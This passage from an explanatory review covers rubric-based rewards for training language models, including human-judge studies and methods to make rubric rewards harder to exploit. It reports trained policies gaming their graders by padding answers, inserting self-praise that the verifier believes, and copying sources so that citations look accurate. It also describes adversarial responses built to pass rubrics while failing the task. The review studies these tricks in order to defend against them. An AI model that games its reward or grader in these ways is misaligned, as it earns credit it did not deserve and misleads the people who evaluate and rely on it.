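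*QUBRIC* reports transfer from instruction following to other kinds of reasoning. Its policy scored an average of 6.3 points higher than a fine-tuned baseline on three benchmarks outside its training data, with a gain of 8.9 points on Chinese legal reasoning. Rubric training with the original prompts gained only 1.7 points, so most of the benefit depended on rewriting the prompts and rubrics together, as *QUBRIC* does.

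Training against a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric*'s small training run on instruction-following prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became 33% shorter. The rubrics came from experts and tested compliance with explicit requests, so adding material probably did little to raise the score.

### What human judges preferred

Tests with answer keys can't show whether a long, open-ended answer has improved. The strongest evidence on such answers comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write research plans. A model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of it graded the plan using the criteria and a reference solution. A plan met a criterion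 only if the relevant part satisfied it and also followed all seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding needless cost.

A version of this model came last in Scale AI's verifier comparison. Goel and colleagues also found models of this kind too lenient. They had the grader list a plan's weaknesses before judging the plan, which brought its verdicts closer to a stronger model's. They also subtracted 1 from the reward, which otherwise ran from 0 to 1, if a plan exceeded 750 words.

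Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
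| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measures expert opinion of them, not their results.

The decline in feasibility resembles the side effects in Scale AI's experiment, but this rubric did cover the problem, in a guideline on cost and effort. During training, the policy's own grader scored the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them as decreasingly efficient, so the verifier was at least partly at fault. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge after about step 120, as the plans filled with unnecessary detail. The researchers used the version from step 100.

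Rubric training raised the share of criteria that a smaller model met from 12.0% to 29.7%. Fine-tuning the model on the reference solutions instead lowered the share to 3.4%, because it copied their style and began to ignore explicit requirements. A policy trained with rubrics only on medical research goals also improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals, which suggests that it had learned what makes a plan good in general. But models graded that test, so the policy could partly have learned what model graders score highly.

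In a second study, training raised human ratings less than it raised a model judge's. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to rate how close a response comes to a native speaker's, using written rubrics for qualities such as fluency and tone, and then used that judge as the reward for training Qwen3-4B. In ten languages, human raters preferred the trained model in 55.7% of comparisons and the original in 35.2%. Their average rating rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, less than half the 0.86-point rise from a separate model judge on the same languages. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that model judges reward a caricature of native style.

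*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also reports that people preferred its system's research reports to a rival's in a blinded comparison of 30 pairs. Both systems were trained on rubrics, so the result shows that one set of rubrics worked better than another but doesn't show whether rubric training helps in general.

Experts preferred Goel and colleagues' trained model, whereas model judges preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained one. Two differences in training probably matter. Goel and colleagues set a strict word limit for the research plans, so the policy couldn't earn credit by writing ever more, and they stopped training before the stronger grader's scores diverged from the training grader's. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy nearly tripled the length of its responses, and they compared the version from the end of its run. The studies also used different judges. Mahmoud and colleagues did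 not show the medical responses to doctors, who might have objected less than the models did to the extra length, or more to the false claims.

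## How can a rubric reward be made harder to exploit?

A policy can earn undeserved reward from the verifier's mistakes or from gaps in the rubric, and most remedies work better on one than on the other. A stronger verifier helps only with the mistakes. Stopping training early limits exploitation but also ends any real learning. Researchers have tried changing the criteria during training, ignoring some of them at each step, and combining the verdicts differently. Others repair the rubric or the grading before training starts.

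### Writing new criteria during training

A rubric's author has to guess what the policy will do wrong. OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds criteria based on the responses the policy writes. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and either the starting model or the policy from the previous step writes eight more. o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones.

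One rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid earns the same score as one that doesn't. Comparing the two responses can produce a criterion against such digressions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. The table shows how often a model judge preferred its responses to a reference model's:

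| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Model-written | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed set for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

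Adding criteria from comparisons raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 2.4, so longer responses probably explain much of the gain. Human-written criteria alone raised the win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-adjusted rate slightly below the starting model's.

The new criteria take no human time, but OnlineRubrics added them to human-written rubrics in this experiment. Human-written rubrics also beat o3-mini's on seven of nine measures across this run and a second one on science and mathematics. OnlineRubrics therefore looks more like a supplement to expert work than a replacement.

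*DR Tulu* applies a similar idea to an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes criteria that stay in place throughout. At every training step, it reads the policy's responses and the sources the policy found. It then adds positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for tricks, such as copying a source word for word so that every citation looks accurate. To keep the rubric short, the system deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same and, of the rest, keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

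The agent's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Most of the gain came from the initial criteria, since leaving out the later ones lowered the score by at most 2 points, though the gap widened as training went on. The method also worked nearly as well with a weak verifier. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both wrote and applied the criteria, the score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, though fixed rubrics would presumably have needed most of that too.

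Nobody checks the criteria that a model writes during training, and frequent changes to them keep changing what the policy is rewarded for. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a permanent set of anchor criteria beside an adaptive set. Its instructions to the model that updates the rubric include a warning that drastic changes can destabilize a policy that is learning well.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the text of the rubric alone and ignores a random share of the criteria at each step. The reward becomes

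(weights of kept criteria met) / (sum of the weights of kept criteria).

All responses to a prompt are graded on the same kept criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, and the selection changes at the next step. Suppose a policy has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well organized" on thousands of prompts. With half of the criteria dropped, the summary earns that credit only about half of the time. A response that is better in many respects will still score higher under almost any selection. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

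They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, regraded the policies on separate benchmarks. Its average scores between steps 400 and 600 were:

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
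| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline that comes with overtraining. The 8B medical policy's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 without dropout, and at 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped. Dropout would therefore have added almost nothing if training had stopped at the peak. In science, dropout raised the 8B policy's peak from 67.5% to 69.8%, but the score still fell by 16 points afterwards, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

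In medicine, every dropout rate from 20% to 50% beat no dropout for the 8B policy, while 60% did slightly worse, presumably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. But the smaller differences may be noise, since the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with half of the criteria dropped, the score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B policy are harder to attribute to chance.

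Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria both cover calling an ambulance and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the largest gain uses the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. In the other pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

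Dropout needs no extra verifier requests and only a small code change, but it doesn't correct the verifier. With half of the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini still credited the 8B medical policy with 37.2% of criteria that Claude rejected, compared with 40.4% without dropout. Dropout can also remove the most important criterion, so on some steps a reply about chest pain would get no credit for mentioning an ambulance.

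POW3R, an existing method, does nearly the opposite and gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses. On the same medical test it scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for unmodified training. The researchers suspect that the criteria POW3R favours are often the ones the policy is learning to game. DR Tulu also favours criteria with a wide spread of scores, but it keeps replacing its criteria, so this result may not apply to it.

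### Making criteria count together

Under a weighted sum, a response can make up for a missing essential item with easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recalculating the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run the same test on any rubric before paying for a training run.

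The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

In the chest-pain rubric, one group could hold the call to emergency services and the ban on blaming indigestion (8 points), and another the explanation and the advice to rest (4 points):

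| Reply | Points added separately | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A: says to call and explains the sign | 0.917 | 0.667 |
| B: says to call, explains the sign, advises rest, but blames indigestion | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| C: only explains the sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: empty | 0.25 | 0 |

B now scores half as much as A, because good advice no longer makes up for the dangerous diagnosis. But C scores the same as an empty reply, even though it explains the warning sign. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

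Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored its responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate physician-written criteria, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
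| Points added separately | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added separately, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of them. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to a lack of absence criteria, which could also explain the two-thirds that grouping did not recover. The lower length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely helped.

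In medicine, a single overall rating did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping. This is the implicit aggregation that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes to the aggregation recovered at most 3.2. Yazdani and colleagues instead replace the sum with a statistical model, which assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of the same underlying quality. That assumption fails when a policy meets criteria by padding its responses.

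None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The researchers did better by fine-tuning the model to imitate responses that had scored best out of six on their rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but its score on GPQA's science questions fell from 41.1 to 36.0. ProRubric's science policy scored 43.9.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the ProRubric groups, was the grader for both medical scores. On a separate set of verdicts, it agreed with physicians (an F1 of 0.62) almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.65), though it did worse on complex responses. Regrouping takes one model request per prompt and no human time.

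### Vetoes and defensive criteria

A veto cancels the entire reward when a response fails one criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional. A response scores 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. With a veto on the emergency call, A and B would keep their points and C and D would get none.

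Vetoes can make rare behaviour harder to learn. If a policy seldom recommends an ambulance, many groups will contain no reply that does, so every reply in them will score 0 and the policy will learn nothing from the other criteria. A developer could avoid this by adding the veto only once the policy meets the criterion fairly often. Vetoes also make verifier errors more harmful, because one wrong verdict can wipe out the reward for a good response.

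Defensive criteria penalize known tricks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes one that *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reported emerging during training. The policy praised its own responses with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the verifier often treated these claims as true. Someone has to read responses to find such a trick, but one criterion against it can then be used for every prompt. The OnlineRubrics experiment tested a fixed set of defensive criteria from the earlier work on checklists. The set improved the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score and the Arena-Hard score but lowered the unadjusted AlpacaEval score. Fixed criteria also don't cover tricks that emerge later.

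### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's gaps before a policy can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should meet every criterion while failing the task.
2. The verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious.
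3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision if the faulty response now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The procedure stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. The attack adds the false claim that Paris is in Asia, and the repaired rubric checks the location too. It would still miss a false population figure, so repairing rubrics in response to attacks can't close every gap of this kind.

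The closest competitor was *Chasing the Tail*, which refines criteria by comparing varied, good responses. This helps late in training, when the policy seldom writes bad responses and the reward must separate excellent ones from good ones. But like other methods that contrast responses, it can miss what the responses have in common.

Across nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing out a faulty response.

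The researchers then trained three small Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 chatbot prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 28.9 to 33.6, compared with 31.9 for *Chasing the Tail*. Without the adjustment, *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead, which suggests that RubricArmor's policy relied less on length. These results are only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, because the tests don't compare the training verifier's score with a stronger verifier's during training.

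RubricArmor needs no expert time and makes its extra model requests once, before training. But one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fills every role except the verifier, so the attacker, quality judge and reviewer could all miss the same mistake. Rubricon's probes for faults carry a similar risk.

Human reviewers seem to fix similar problems. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training for agent safety, human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than rubrics from three leading models. This suggests that the reviewers mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague. Showing reviewers a response that games the rubric might help them find those criteria faster.

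### Leaving less to the verifier's judgment

Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, work on tasks that involve images, where a program can check many of the criteria. A grading model copies a value, such as a time or an option letter, from the response, and the program compares it with the correct value. The grading model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake. For criteria that need judgment, it sees a written reference but not the image, because with the image it might solve the task itself and credit an answer the response never gave.

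The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The last two columns show how often the faulty responses received undeserved credit:

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

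Accuracy on ordinary responses was nearly the same in all three cases, so a developer who tested only ordinary responses would miss the difference. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to 18% of the adversarial responses, which is a lot if a policy learns to produce them.

On 15 image benchmarks, policies trained with this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than policies trained with RLVR on the same data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of safer grading from the effects of the extra criteria and the veto.

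A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the verifier's training data. The share would be much lower for medical advice, where a program could compare a dose with a guideline but couldn't tell whether an explanation was clear. The method also requires a trained verifier, for which several leading models labelled responses to about 18,000 prompts.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on verifier errors | Effect on missing criteria | Added work |
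|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu | Can penalize tricks that fool the verifier | Add them during training | Model requests at every step |
| Rubric Dropout | Makes them pay less reliably | None | Almost none |
| ProRubric | Little | Failure clauses cover some | One model request per prompt |
| Vetoes | Make some of them costlier | None | Someone must mark the essential criteria |
| Defensive criteria | Penalize known tricks | Cover known faults | People must find the tricks |
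| RubricArmor | Clearer criteria are easier to judge | Adds them before training | Up to seven rounds per prompt |
| Program checks | Reduce them directly | None | Checking code and a trained verifier |

Most of these remedies use more computing time to reduce the time needed from experts. Vetoes and defensive criteria need some human judgment, but a domain expert could probably mark the one or two essential criteria in a rubric quickly.

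The evidence that these remedies work comes almost entirely from grading by other models. People graded sample responses to help choose OnlineRubrics' verifier, and physicians' verdicts helped check ProRubric's judge. But the main results for OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu, Rubric Dropout, ProRubric, RubricArmor and the image tasks rely on models or answer keys to grade the trained policies. Without an expert comparison like the one Goel and colleagues ran, a remedy could look successful when it had only taught the policy to score well with a second model.

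Since the remedies act at different stages, developers could combine several. For example, RubricArmor could repair a rubric before ProRubric groups its criteria. But random dropout would switch off a veto whenever it removed the essential criterion, so a developer using both would have to exempt essential criteria from dropout.
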